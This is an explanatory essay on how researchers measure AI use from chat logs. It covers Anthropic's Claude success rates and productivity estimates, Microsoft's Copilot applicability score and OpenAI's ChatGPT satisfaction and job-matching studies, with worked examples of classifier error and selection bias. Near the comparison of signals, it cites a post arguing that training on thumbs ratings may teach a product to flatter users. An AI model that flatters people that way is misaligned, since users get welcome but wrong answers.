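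A single retry can produce a large gap in success rates. Suppose every exchange has a 49% chance of solving the problem, regardless of what happened before. A user who tries up to twice fails only if both attempts fail, so the success rate is 1 − 0.51², or 74%, which is higher than the 67% on Claude.ai. Real attempts aren't independent, since Claude is more likely to fail at a problem it has already failed to solve, but users also give it new information after a failure.

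Some API records cover only part of a task. Claude Code splits a programming job into many smaller API calls, and by February 2026 these had become a large share of the API traffic Anthropic sampled. One call might only open a file. A classifier given only this call could mark it as a success because the file opened, or as a failure because the program still has a bug.

Appel and colleagues say the success rate may be higher on Claude.ai because back-and-forth lets users clarify what they want and correct mistakes. This may well be true, but comparing the two rates can't establish it, because the unit of measurement changes along with the amount of back-and-forth. Anthropic could test this by splitting Claude.ai conversations into single exchanges and running the same classifier on each one. If the success rate fell to about 49%, differences between businesses and consumers would explain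 little of the gap.

### What classifier errors do to the rates

The success rates also need correcting for the classifier's mistakes, which don't simply cancel out. Let p be the true success rate, a the share of true successes that the classifier recognises, and b the share of true failures that it recognises. The observed rate q combines correctly recognised successes with failures that slip through:

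q = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

Solving for the true rate gives:

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier correctly labels 90% of successes and 70% of failures. An observed success rate of 67% would then mean a true rate of (0.67 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 62%, and an observed 49% would mean (0.49 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 32%. The correction lowers both rates and widens the gap between them from 18 to about 30 percentage points. The lower rate falls much further because more of its records are failures, which the classifier can mislabel as successes.

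If the classifier does better than chance and makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, the true gap is wider than the observed one, and the observed rates still show correctly which group does better. But the error rates may differ between the API and Claude.ai. An exchange from the middle of a job often looks unfinished, so the classifier might recognise only 60% of successes in the API while catching 90% of failures. The true API success rate would then be 78%, higher than the rate for Claude.ai.

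| Assumed classifier accuracy | True rate, Claude.ai | True rate, API |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect on both | 67% | 49% |
| Recognises 90% of successes and 70% of failures on both | 62% | 32% |
| The same on Claude.ai, but 60% and 90% in the API | 62% | 78% |

Correcting the rates requires a good estimate of the classifier's accuracy, and the quality of that estimate depends on how many records people have checked by hand. If researchers had checked 50 true failures and the classifier had caught 70% of them, the margin of error on the 70% would be about 13 percentage points. The corrected rate for Claude.ai could then be from about 51% to 68%. Checking a few hundred more failures would narrow that range.

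### Success on longer tasks

Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In the January report, Anthropic compared the success rate of each O*NET task with Claude's estimate of how long a person would need to do it alone. In the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. A straight line fitted to the results crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the decline was much slower, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

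Anthropic compares these figures with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's main time horizon measure is the length of the longest task, in human working time, that a model completes in at least half of its attempts. Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 2 hours on METR's software benchmark.

Anthropic says the 19-hour figure is an extrapolation. It assumes that success keeps falling in a straight line well beyond the average task, which Claude estimated at about three hours. The API line predicts a success rate above 50% at 1.7 hours, the estimated length of the average API record, yet the overall API rate was 49%. This is probably because the line describes averages for different kinds of task, while the overall rate counts every record, so a few very common tasks with low success could pull the overall rate down. Whatever the reason, it would be a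 mistake to tell a business that its own 3.5-hour jobs have an even chance of success.

Claude's estimates of how long tasks take are also uncertain. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) tested them on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own, a good result for Claude given that it saw only a title and a short description of each task. However, Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, so the true differences in length are probably larger than its estimates suggest.

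Claude's success rate was only slightly lower on harder requests. Claude.ai requests that needed less than a high school education to understand succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 66% for those at college level. The gap may be small because users choose what to ask.

### Tasks that users choose

METR gives every model the same tasks, whether or not anyone expects the model to manage them, but Claude's users choose which tasks to bring. According to Anthropic, users consider how likely Claude is to succeed, how much effort the task takes to explain, and how much time they would save. A lawyer who has seen Claude invent a court case may still use it to shorten emails but stop asking it for precedents. Those requests then disappear from the log, and the success rate goes up.

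Users can also divide a task into parts that Claude can handle. Someone writing a funding application might ask for the summary, the budget and the timetable in separate conversations, then write the scientific case without help. If all three conversations succeed, the measured success rate is 100%, but Claude has not shown that it can write a whole funding application.

Selection can also lower the rate. A user who gets a bad answer may start a new conversation and succeed there, which counts as one failure and one success even though the user completed the task. People also try difficult tasks out of curiosity, especially when a new model comes out.

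For these reasons, the success rate is not the chance that Claude would complete a task drawn at random from the economy. It isn't a reliable measure of progress either. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and 80% of the tasks users bring are easy. The measured success rate is 78%. A better model then succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and users who notice the improvement start bringing equal numbers of each. The measured rate falls to 72.5%, even though the new model is better at both kinds of task.

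With a fixed benchmark, the score would have risen from 60% to 72.5%. Benchmarks are therefore better for comparing models, but METR's comparison covers software tasks that someone had to select. The logs also cover recipes, contracts and lesson plans, as people actually request them. Anthropic calls its version an effective task horizon, which reflects both the model and the user's behaviour. That seems a fair description, as long as readers don't take the 19 hours to be a capability of the model.

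### Do people get better at using Claude?

If success depends partly on the user, it may improve with practice. Using data from 5 to 12 February 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Conversations by the longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to be successful. (Anthropic's headline describes this as a 10% higher success rate, which is a relative difference.)

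Experienced users might have a higher success rate because they bring tasks that Claude is good at. To check this, the researchers compared conversations within the same O*NET task and the same narrow group of requests, such as financial analysis and valuation for specific companies. The gap shrank to about 3 points. When they also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use (work, personal or coursework), it rose to about 4 points.

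Adding controls can widen a gap if the experienced group has more of something that lowers success. Experienced users have fewer personal conversations, and personal requests had a high success rate in November, which may be why the gap grew. Whatever the reason, differences in task type don't explain most of the gap.

Anthropic considers learning by doing a possible reason why experienced users succeed more often, but acknowledges two others. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. This dropout could easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed 76% of the time and the other half 52%, for an average of 64%, and nobody improves. If 80% of the first group stay for six months but only 40% of the second, the remaining users will average 68%, 4 points higher than new users.

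Controlling for task, country and model can't remove this effect, because the two groups may still differ in how well they understand the subject. In the Claude Code study, users whom the classifier rated as experts in the task succeeded more often than novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. People who give up on sessions more often may also be more likely to give up on the product.

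The expertise ratings are also weak evidence, because the classifier infers expertise partly from whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so the rating may depend on how the session went. But the ratings suggest that much of what looks like skill with AI could come from knowledge of the subject, which a person may have had long before opening an account.

Time since sign-up is also a crude measure of experience. Someone who opened an account a year ago and used it twice counts as experienced, while someone who has used Claude every day for five months does not. This would tend to hide any learning. On the other hand, experienced users may be better at showing that a task succeeded, for example by confirming that a fix worked before they leave.

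A better test would follow the same people from their first month, include those who later left, and compare them with new users in the same months to account for improvements in the models. Anthropic says it will be able to separate these effects more cleanly over time. Some learning seems likely, since most people get better at most tools with practice, but 4 points isn't an estimate of how much a new user will improve by continuing to use Claude.

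### Success rates and exposure

Anthropic also used success rates to revise its measure of how much of a job AI can do. The older measure was the share of an occupation's tasks that appeared in the logs. When all samples through November 2025 were combined, 49% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks in the logs. The new measure, effective AI coverage, weights each task by its success rate and by the time workers spend on it.

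This changes the ranking of occupations a good deal. Data entry workers move up because, although only two of their nine tasks appear in the logs, one of them is entering data from source documents, which takes up most of their time and has a high success rate. Microbiologists move down because the half of their tasks that appear in the logs don't include the laboratory work that fills much of their day.

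Radiologists also score higher on the new measure, because Claude's success rate is high for interpreting diagnostic images and writing reports on them. That rate is hard to trust because the people asking may be patients, as with the physical therapy tasks. Claude also judges its own interpretations without access to a later diagnosis, so the rate doesn't measure how many tumours it missed.

### How success rates changed the productivity estimate

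In November 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that AI could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for ten years, which would roughly double the recent growth rate. In January, Anthropic added success rates to the same calculation.

For each conversation, Claude first estimates how long a professional would need without AI and how long the work took with it. The gain is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two times. If a task would take 60 minutes without AI and took 12 with it, the gain is ln(60/12), or 1.61. Tasks that don't appear in the sample get a gain of zero.

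The calculation then multiplies each gain by the task's importance in the economy, using a standard result called Hulten's theorem. Claude estimates what share of an occupation's working time goes to the task, and official data give the occupation's share of all US wages. If the task takes up 10% of the time in an occupation that earns 2% of all wages, it adds 1.61 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0032 to the total, which would raise productivity by about 0.32% over the decade, or 0.03% a year. Adding up all the tasks gives the 1.8 points.

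To account for failures, Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by its success rate before calculating the total. With a success rate of 67%, the gain in the example falls from 1.61 to 1.08, and its contribution from 0.0032 to 0.0022. The total fell from 1.8 to 1.2 points using Claude.ai data and to 1.0 using API data. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* is about right for the API data, where the cut was 44%, but the cut using Claude.ai data was only a third.

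Multiplying 1.8 by the API's 49% success rate would give about 0.9, but the API estimate fell only to about 1.0. They differ because the calculation weights tasks by their importance in the economy, not by how often they appear in the API. The tasks that matter most for the total must have succeeded somewhat more often than average, at around 56%.

Anthropic also varied some of the other assumptions:

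| Version of the estimate | Added growth per year, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for success | 1.2 (Claude.ai), 1.0 (API) |
| Tasks hard to substitute for one another, no success adjustment | 0.7–0.9 |
| Tasks hard to substitute, adjusted for success | 0.8 (Claude.ai), 0.6 (API) |
| Tasks easy to substitute, no success adjustment | 2.2–2.6 |
| Including every task with at least 15 conversations, no success adjustment | About 5 |

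The Claude.ai estimate includes only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample of a million. Anthropic says it chose this threshold because it reproduces the earlier estimate of 1.8, which came from a sample of 100,000. With the privacy minimum of 15 conversations instead, many more tasks count as sped up, and the estimate rises to about 5. The agreement between the two studies therefore does not independently confirm the 1.8, and the choice of threshold affects the estimate more than the success rates do.

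Substitution between tasks also has a large effect. Suppose a teacher spends 20 hours a week preparing lessons and 20 hours in the classroom, and AI makes preparation five times as fast. The original method takes a weighted geometric mean of the speedups, √(5 × 1), which makes the teacher 2.24 times as productive. But if the teacher gives the same lessons as before, the week shrinks from 40 hours to 24, a factor of only 1.67. Anthropic's version with hard-to-substitute tasks, where the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, gives the same figure of 1.67. This version seems more sensible for a job like teaching, where more preparation can't replace time with the pupils.

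Multiplying by the success rate also assumes, generously, that failures waste no time. Anthropic justifies this by supposing that a task consists of smaller parts and that workers use AI only on the parts where it works. In reality, people often discover a failure only after trying. In the 60-minute example, a worker who always tries Claude first spends 12 minutes, then has to do the whole task by hand in 33% of cases, for an average of 31.8 minutes. The gain is then ln(60/31.8), or 0.63, instead of 1.08. If every task were like this one, the 1.8 points would fall to about 0.7.

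If the worker also needs 10 minutes to check each answer, the average rises to 41.8 minutes and the equivalent estimate falls further, to about 0.4. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they can't see time spent on checking outside the conversation. That time may be considerable, since Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck for agents' output at Anthropic. On the other hand, a conversation that the classifier marks as a failure may still have saved the user some time, which the success adjustment doesn't count.

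The most important assumption is probably the time saved per task. Tamkin and McCrory put it at about 80%, while the randomised trials they cite found savings of 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and, in some cases, negative savings. If every task saved 40% instead of 80%, the gain per task would fall from 1.61 to 0.51, and the 1.8 points would become about 0.6 before any adjustment for success. Adjusting the trial results for success would count some failures twice, because the trials already include the time participants lost to bad answers. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Anthropic's estimate with a much lower one by the economist Daron Acemoglu and attributes the entire difference to this assumption, which Acemoglu based on controlled experiments. The trials mostly tested older models, so they may understate the savings from current ones.

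Selection also affects the estimate, because the calculation applies the time savings and success rates from Claude's users to every instance of a task in the US economy, including those that workers still do without Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that people probably use Claude for the instances where they expect it to be most useful. If a paralegal gives Claude the five simplest contracts out of twenty, a 67% success rate on those five doesn't show how well Claude would do on the other fifteen, and multiplying by 0.67 doesn't correct for the difference.

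The estimate also assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models never improve. Slower adoption would lower the true figure, and better models would raise it, perhaps by a lot. In Anthropic's later project *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, readers enter their own expectations about AI's capabilities and adoption, and a model calculates what those would mean for the US economy in 2030.

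## Success judged by users' reactions: Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT

Claude's success rate depends on a model's reading of the transcript, but users also have some idea of whether they got the help they asked for. Copilot and ChatGPT users can click a thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, and many write another message, which may contain thanks or a complaint. Microsoft's researchers studied the thumbs ratings, and OpenAI's studied the next message. Both studies still rely on a language model for much of the judging, because users' reactions are scarce and often hard to interpret.

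### Why the thumbs have their own sample

Tomlinson and colleagues drew two samples from US conversations with the free Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. The uniform sample has about 100,000 conversations, each equally likely to be selected. The rated sample has another 100,000, all with at least one thumbs up or down. The researchers used the rated sample only to measure what share of the feedback on each work activity was positive. Almost everything else in the study comes from the uniform sample.

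The reason is selection. Suppose that 80% of recipe requests and 80% of programming requests leave the user satisfied. If 1% of both satisfied and dissatisfied recipe users rate the response, 80% of their ratings are positive. Now suppose that 1% of satisfied programmers leave a rating, but 4% of dissatisfied ones do. Then 0.8% of programming conversations get a thumbs up (80% × 1%) and 0.8% get a thumbs down (20% × 4%), so only half the ratings are positive even though programmers are as satisfied as recipe users.

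The rated sample would also distort how common each activity appears. In this example, users rate 1.6% of programming conversations and 1% of recipe conversations, so programming is overrepresented by 60% relative to recipes. Tomlinson and colleagues worry about this kind of difference, since people who do some tasks may be more critical than people who do others. The design of the feedback buttons may also matter. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed users to examine how ChatGPT's feedback features shape what they contribute.

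### What the user wants and what the AI does

In the printer conversation, the secretary is trying to fix a computer problem, while the chatbot is giving technical advice. Microsoft's instructions to its classifier use nearly the same example, in which the user's goal is "Resolve computer problems" and the AI's action is "Advise others on the design or use of technologies". People in many jobs resolve computer problems, but advising others on technology is closer to the work of a support technician.

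The task a user wants help with and the task the AI performs are sometimes the same. If a user asks Copilot to check the spelling in a research paper, both count as editing written materials. The AI's work does not count as writing research papers, even if the user is ultimately trying to write one.

On average, a conversation matched about three activities as user goals and six as AI actions. In 40% of conversations, no activity appeared on both lists. "Purchase goods or services" was 118 times as common among user goals as among AI actions, while training others to use equipment was 16 times as common among AI actions as among user goals.

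Tomlinson and colleagues use the distinction to suggest how jobs might change. Workers may keep doing the activities that often appear as user goals, with AI's help, and may delegate those that often appear as AI actions. This goes beyond what the conversations show, though. When Copilot explains a tax rule to someone at home, it does a tax adviser's work without a tax adviser having delegated it.

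### Building the applicability score

The AI applicability score combines these labels into one number per occupation. For user goals, the formula is:

score = sum over the occupation's activities of (covered × completion × scope × weight)

*Covered* is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. A conversation that matches several activities is split equally among them. Of the 332 activities, 127 were covered as user goals and 87 as AI actions.

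*Completion* is the share of the activity's conversations in which the AI completed the user's task. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, labels each conversation complete, partially complete or not complete, and only those labelled complete count. Tomlinson and colleagues use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to check these labels, not to calculate the score.

*Scope* measures how much of the activity the AI could handle with the ability it showed in the conversation. For example, restoring a printer's network connection is only a small part of resolving computer problems, which also includes replacing broken parts. The classifier assigns one of six levels from "none" to "complete", and the formula uses the share of conversations rated "moderate" or higher.

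*Weight* is the activity's importance in the occupation. In O*NET surveys, workers report whether a task is relevant to their job and rate its importance from 1 to 5. The researchers multiply relevance by 2 to the power of importance, so each extra point of importance doubles the weight. They then scale the weights to add up to 1.

A hypothetical school secretary's job consists of three tasks, all relevant to every secretary. Answering parents' questions has an importance of 4, and the other two tasks have an importance of 3. The raw weights are 16, 8 and 8, or 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 as shares of the total. All figures in this example are invented.

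| Activity | Weight | Share of user goals | Completion | Scope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering parents' questions | 0.50 | 1.2% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.270 |
| Editing letters | 0.25 | 2.0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| Distributing post and supplies | 0.25 | 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **User-goal score** | | | | | **0.390** |

The post contributes nothing because its share is below 0.05%. The researchers then repeat the calculation for AI actions. If completion stays the same but scope falls to 0.50 for questions and 0.40 for letters, these contribute 0.225 and 0.080, for a total of 0.305. The final score is the average of this total and the earlier one, or about 0.35. The real average for secretaries and administrative assistants was 0.24.

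Physical tasks get a weight of zero on the AI side. Without this rule, the secretary's post would have counted in the real data, where "Distribute materials, supplies, or resources" was 11 times as common among AI actions as among user goals. Copilot was presumably providing text and links, not physical items.

The score can change abruptly at the 0.05% cut-off. If the share for distributing post rose from 0.04% to 0.05%, the secretary's user-goal score would jump by 0.095, although only one conversation in ten thousand had changed. But the score wouldn't move if the share for editing letters rose from 2% to 10%. Tomlinson and colleagues chose this design partly because people use a free consumer chatbot for a different mix of tasks than they do at work. An activity only has to be reasonably common to count, so its exact popularity among Copilot users doesn't affect the score.

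The cut-off deals with only part of the representativeness problem, because an activity that workers do with AI only in specialised products can still fall below it in Copilot. The ranking of occupations stays similar when the cut-off changes, but the absolute figures change greatly. With a cut-off of 1%, almost no workers have half of their work covered, while with 0.01% almost all do. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore reject statements about the share of occupations that use AI for a given fraction of their tasks. Such statements were a main result of Anthropic's first study.

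Coverage also determines most of the ranking. A ranking based on coverage alone has a rank correlation of 0.88 with the final one. Adding scope raises this to 0.95, and adding completion raises it to 1. Completion has little effect partly because it varies only from 0.80 to 0.94 across 22 broad occupational groups.

Completion and scope still change some occupations' rankings considerably. Graphic designers and several other artistic occupations rank in the top 3% by coverage, but near the middle when completion and scope are included, because Copilot often failed at visual design. Telemarketers rise from 69th to 8th.

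### Copilot use in 2024

People mostly used Copilot to learn, communicate, explain and write. The scores are therefore highest for occupations that create, process or pass on information.

| Occupational group | Coverage | Completion | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Sales | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
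| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Healthcare support | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Cleaning and maintenance has the highest completion rate of any group, 0.94, which is surprising for a chatbot. This is probably because people ask how to do things like clear a blocked gutter, and Copilot completes the request by explaining, even though it doesn't clear the gutter. Low coverage and scope keep the group's overall score down.

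Among individual occupations, interpreters and translators scored highest at 0.49, followed by historians at 0.46 and writers at 0.45. Phlebotomists, who draw blood, scored 0.02. Scores differ between versions of the study. The Decoder reported 0.32 for sales and 0.30 for computing from the original release, but both are 0.29 in the revised version.

The scores agree fairly well with an earlier forecast by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of how much work language models could speed up (a correlation of 0.73). But their correlation with wages is only 0.13, weaker than in earlier research. Part of the difference comes from weighting occupations by the number of people they employ, because sales and office jobs score highly and employ millions of people at fairly low wages. If every occupation counts equally, the correlation with wages rises to 0.17 for user goals and 0.32 for AI actions.

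Average applicability rose over the nine months, mainly because use became more varied. In January, 20 kinds of user goal made up 75% of activity, and by September it took 28 to reach that share. However, a separate analysis by Rebecca Hicke and Kiran Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users narrowed their range of tasks over the same period. The added variety therefore probably came from new users with different needs, which would mean that applicability rose mainly because Copilot's users changed, not because AI could do more for each occupation.

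These results describe a 2024 chatbot, and the low scores for image-making are particularly likely to be out of date. Tomlinson and colleagues note that models have improved dramatically since then, and they single out agents, which can carry out work over many steps, as an important advance. They point to the 2026 workplace study by Counts and colleagues for newer results from the same method.

### Satisfaction in the next message

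According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a company blog's summary of the study by Chatterji and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers judged ChatGPT users' satisfaction from their follow-up messages, labelling each interaction Good, Bad or Unknown. Good interactions were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

If the Unknowns are left out, a ratio of three means that 75% of interactions were Good, and a ratio of four means 80%. By topic, the ratio was over 7 for self-expression (at least 87% Good), 2.7 for technical help (73%) and 1.7 for multimedia, such as making images (63%).

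Satisfaction also varied with what the user wanted. The study separates Asking, which UNU describes as seeking advice or information, from Doing, where the user wants ChatGPT to perform a task, and Expressing, where the user shares thoughts without expecting action. Search Engine Journal quotes the study as finding that Asking messages "are consistently rated as having higher quality" by both the classifier and users.

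Chatterji and colleagues found that their satisfaction classifier agreed only marginally with human judgements of messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The classifier's agreement with user feedback on Asking gives some reassurance about broad patterns, but it can't show that the labels for single messages are right.

A user's next message can be very informative when it explains what went wrong. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) tested a satisfaction classifier on conversations with an older chatbot. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on satisfied and dissatisfied users, was about 75% without the user's next message and about 95% with it. The next message helped less on a second dataset, where users didn't have to describe what was wrong with a bad reply. It raised balanced F1, another accuracy measure with a maximum of 100,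 from about 65 to 71. The classifier wasn't trained on that dataset, which probably explains some of the weaker performance. But ChatGPT users, like those in the second dataset, don't have to explain what was wrong with a reply.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of software developers' prompts, uses rules to judge satisfaction from users' replies. It counts thanks or a smooth move to the next step as satisfaction, and an error directly caused by the AI's suggestion as dissatisfaction. If the user pastes in a new error message without comment, it labels the reply "Cannot Judge".

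The printer conversation shows how fine these distinctions are. After the first suggestion fails, the secretary reports a new error. If Claude's suggestion caused it, the secretary counts as dissatisfied under these rules. If the secretary just copied the error into the chat and the cause is unclear, the label could be "Cannot Judge".

The classifier's instructions can also change the ratio of Good to Bad. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) studies users who continue a conversation while dissatisfied. Its prompt for GPT-5.1 defines a message as dissatisfied if the user "might be feeling dissatisfied", even without an explicit complaint. A classifier with these instructions would probably count more users as dissatisfied than one that requires a clear complaint, which would lower the ratio even if the conversations were the same.

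The Unknowns are a bigger problem for the overall figure. Suppose that out of 100 interactions, 20 are Good, 5 are Bad and 75 are Unknown. The ratio of Good to Bad is four, but users could have been satisfied in anywhere from 20% to 95% of the interactions. A user may close the window without reacting because the answer was perfect or because they gave up. If a growing share of disappointed users leave without complaining, the ratio rises.

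### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Who or what judges | Conversations it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs, in Tomlinson and colleagues | The user | Only those where the user clicks | Some users and tasks attract more clicks than others |
| Next message, in Chatterji and colleagues | A model reading the user's reply | Those where the user writes again | Silence and neutral replies are ambiguous |
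| Completion label, in Tomlinson and colleagues | A model reading the conversation | All | The model often can't see whether the answer worked |

A satisfied user may also have the wrong answer, and may not find out for months that a claim about tax law was false. Users also sometimes reject correct answers. *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a tax assistant that correctly tells a user they owe $4,200 and gets a thumbs down. The post argues that the button measures both how good an answer is and how welcome it is, so a company that trains its product on these ratings may teach it to flatter people.

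Despite these problems, Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of more than 0.75 across work activities between the share of thumbs feedback that was positive and the completion rate. Both are high for writing and low for visual design and data analysis. The ChatGPT results look similar, with low satisfaction for multimedia and technical help. In the Copilot data, explaining, advising and training make up seven of the 15 activities with the highest completion rates, but they don't stand out in the same way in the thumbs feedback. The model that labels completion may be more likely than a user to count an explanation as completing the task.

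Agreement about single conversations is much weaker. When Hicke and Tomlinson tested the completion classifier on WildChat, it agreed with two people at kappas of 0.29 and 0.12. The two people agreed with each other only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.25).

As with Claude's success rates, a classifier that often misjudges single conversations can still rank activities correctly if it beats chance and its error rates are similar for every activity. The error rates are probably not similar here, because some failures are much easier to notice than others. Users can easily see when an image has the wrong text on it, and they complain in the conversation, where the classifier can detect it. Someone who asks about a medical condition may have no way to check the answer. Among common activities, researching health, law and culture received some of the highest shares of positive feedback.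 Copilot may have been better at these, but users and the classifier could also have missed the same mistakes. A correlation between user feedback and the classifier's ratings can't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would need experts to check a sample of the answers, including ones that no user rated.

### Applicability and job loss

Many readers took the applicability score as a forecast of which jobs AI would eliminate. In August 2025, Allen (2025) reported in a headline in *AI and the Future of Work* that Microsoft had identified the "Jobs Most Vulnerable to GenAI". About a week later, on 21 August, Microsoft responded with *Applicability vs. job displacement*, which states that the study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated".

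Microsoft acknowledges several limits to its study. O*NET lists a job's tasks but leaves out much of the judgement and context needed to do them well. The data come from people who knew about Copilot, had access to it and felt comfortable using it, and it is very hard to tell their use for work from their use for leisure. The study also covers only chatbots, not other forms of AI.

The formula supports this reply, since it doesn't include wages, prices or demand for the work. The scores would be hard to defend as a ranking of jobs at risk. Passenger attendants, who look after travellers on trains, buses and ships, score 0.38, slightly above web developers at 0.35. Much of an attendant's job is giving people information, which Copilot often does, but a chatbot can't help someone off a train.

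Tomlinson and colleagues also warn against assuming that delegation destroys jobs while assistance protects them. Cash machines took over a core task of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers rose because cheaper branches allowed banks to open more of them. Automation can therefore increase employment in an occupation, though this example doesn't show that it usually does. A low score doesn't guarantee that a job is safe either, especially when the score comes from a 2024 chatbot that couldn't do much of what current agents can.

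Even so, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses the scores in its AI exposure categories, according to Tomlinson and colleagues.

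## Who sends the messages: linking ChatGPT and Claude logs to their users

A chatbot log shows what someone asked for, but seldom what they do for a living. To learn who the users are, researchers need information from outside the conversation. OpenAI has matched ChatGPT users to employment data and used the job roles people give when they sign up for a business plan. Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked their answers to their sessions. All of these methods reach some users more easily than others, so the linked samples have their own selection problems.

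### Matching ChatGPT users to jobs

Chatterji and colleagues studied about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. They estimated users' gender from their first names and, for a sample of users, added data on education and employment. They found that early users were disproportionately male but that the gap had narrowed greatly by July 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people with typically feminine names made up over half of the users whose gender the company could infer in the first quarter of 2026.

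OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes its gender estimates as a best approximation. The company looks up a random sample of users' first names in existing datasets of names and genders, and leaves out names that are neither typically masculine nor typically feminine. Suppose a sample has 50 women and 50 men, and the method can classify 90% of the women's names but only 70% of the men's. Women would then be 45 of the 80 classified users, and would appear to be 56% of all users. It is therefore more certain that the gender gap has narrowed than that women are now the majority.

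To study users' jobs and education, Chatterji and colleagues used a data clean room, a secure environment that combines message labels with employment data but releases only results for groups. A researcher might submit a query to find what share of messages from users with a bachelor's degree are about work. If the query is approved, the system runs it and returns the figure for the group. The team had no direct access to data on individual users and reports no results for groups of fewer than 100 users.

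This protects people well, but it hides small occupations. The researchers also couldn't open a user's record to check whether the listed job was out of date.

Coverage is a bigger concern, because the employment results describe only the users who could be matched. UNU reports that work accounted for 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with one and 48% from those with a graduate degree. Any weighted average of these figures is at least 37%, but work made up only 27% of all consumer messages by June 2025. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the overall share was 47% a year earlier. But the matched users are probably also more likely to have jobs than ChatGPT users in general, who include students and retired people.

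The match also made it possible to test directly whether tasks reveal jobs. Harvard (2025) reported that two activities ranked highest in nearly every occupation, documenting or recording information and making decisions and solving problems. Salespeople used ChatGPT more for decisions and problem-solving than for selling, and people in education used it more for decisions and problem-solving than for teaching or training. David Deming, an economist who co-wrote the ChatGPT paper, later reviewed usage studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that the same seven work activities dominated in nearly every occupation.

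These categories are very broad, though. O*NET has only 41 activities at this level, and "making decisions and solving problems" could describe part of almost any job. A finer list might better distinguish a teacher from a sales representative.

### Tasks from other people's jobs

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) used a finer list of job groups. It analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from the individual accounts of US users who had given their department or role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, a paid plan for teams. The study covers eight groups (customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales) and excludes anyone whose role didn't fit exactly one of them.

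A model first assigned each message to one of O*NET's detailed work activities, using up to nine earlier messages as context. The researchers then checked whether that activity fell within the user's "occupational boundary", which contains every activity that O*NET links to the user's group of jobs, plus activities with a very similar meaning. Software measures similarity by converting each activity's description into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Identical descriptions score 1, and an activity that scores at least 0.80 against one inside the boundary is also included.

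| Category | Definition | Share of work messages |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Resembles the work of most of the occupation groups, such as writing emails | 61.5% |
| Within occupation | Falls inside the user's own boundary | 21.8% |
| Cross-occupation | Falls outside it and belongs to another group | 16.8% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. OpenAI's headline figure leaves out the generic messages:

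16.8 / (21.8 + 16.8) = 43.5%

About one in six work messages concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. Among work messages specific enough to belong to an occupation, the share was more than two in five, ranging from 28% to 77% across the eight groups.

Even 43.5% may be too low, because the researchers excluded messages that matched occupations outside the eight groups, such as healthcare, and all of these would have counted as cross-occupation. Adding five such messages for every 100 in the sample would raise the figure to 50% (21.8 out of 43.6).

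Inferring jobs from a log requires working in the opposite direction, from the task to the person. We need to know how likely someone who asks for help with marketing is to work in marketing. Marketing tasks made up an average of 8.9% of messages in the seven other groups. Suppose each of the eight groups sends 1,000 messages, and 250 of the marketers' messages are about marketing (an invented figure). The other groups then send about 620 messages about marketing, so marketers send only 29% of the marketing messages. A pipeline that assigns all of these messages to marketing jobs would be wrong about the sender's job for most of them.

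The school secretary's printer is a typical case, since troubleshooting computer applications and systems ranked among the three most common engineering-related tasks in all seven of the other groups. Generic messages also cause errors when a pipeline has to choose one O*NET task for each conversation. If an accountant asks Claude to tidy up a paragraph, the request may be counted as editors' work.

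### Are the occupational boundaries wrong?

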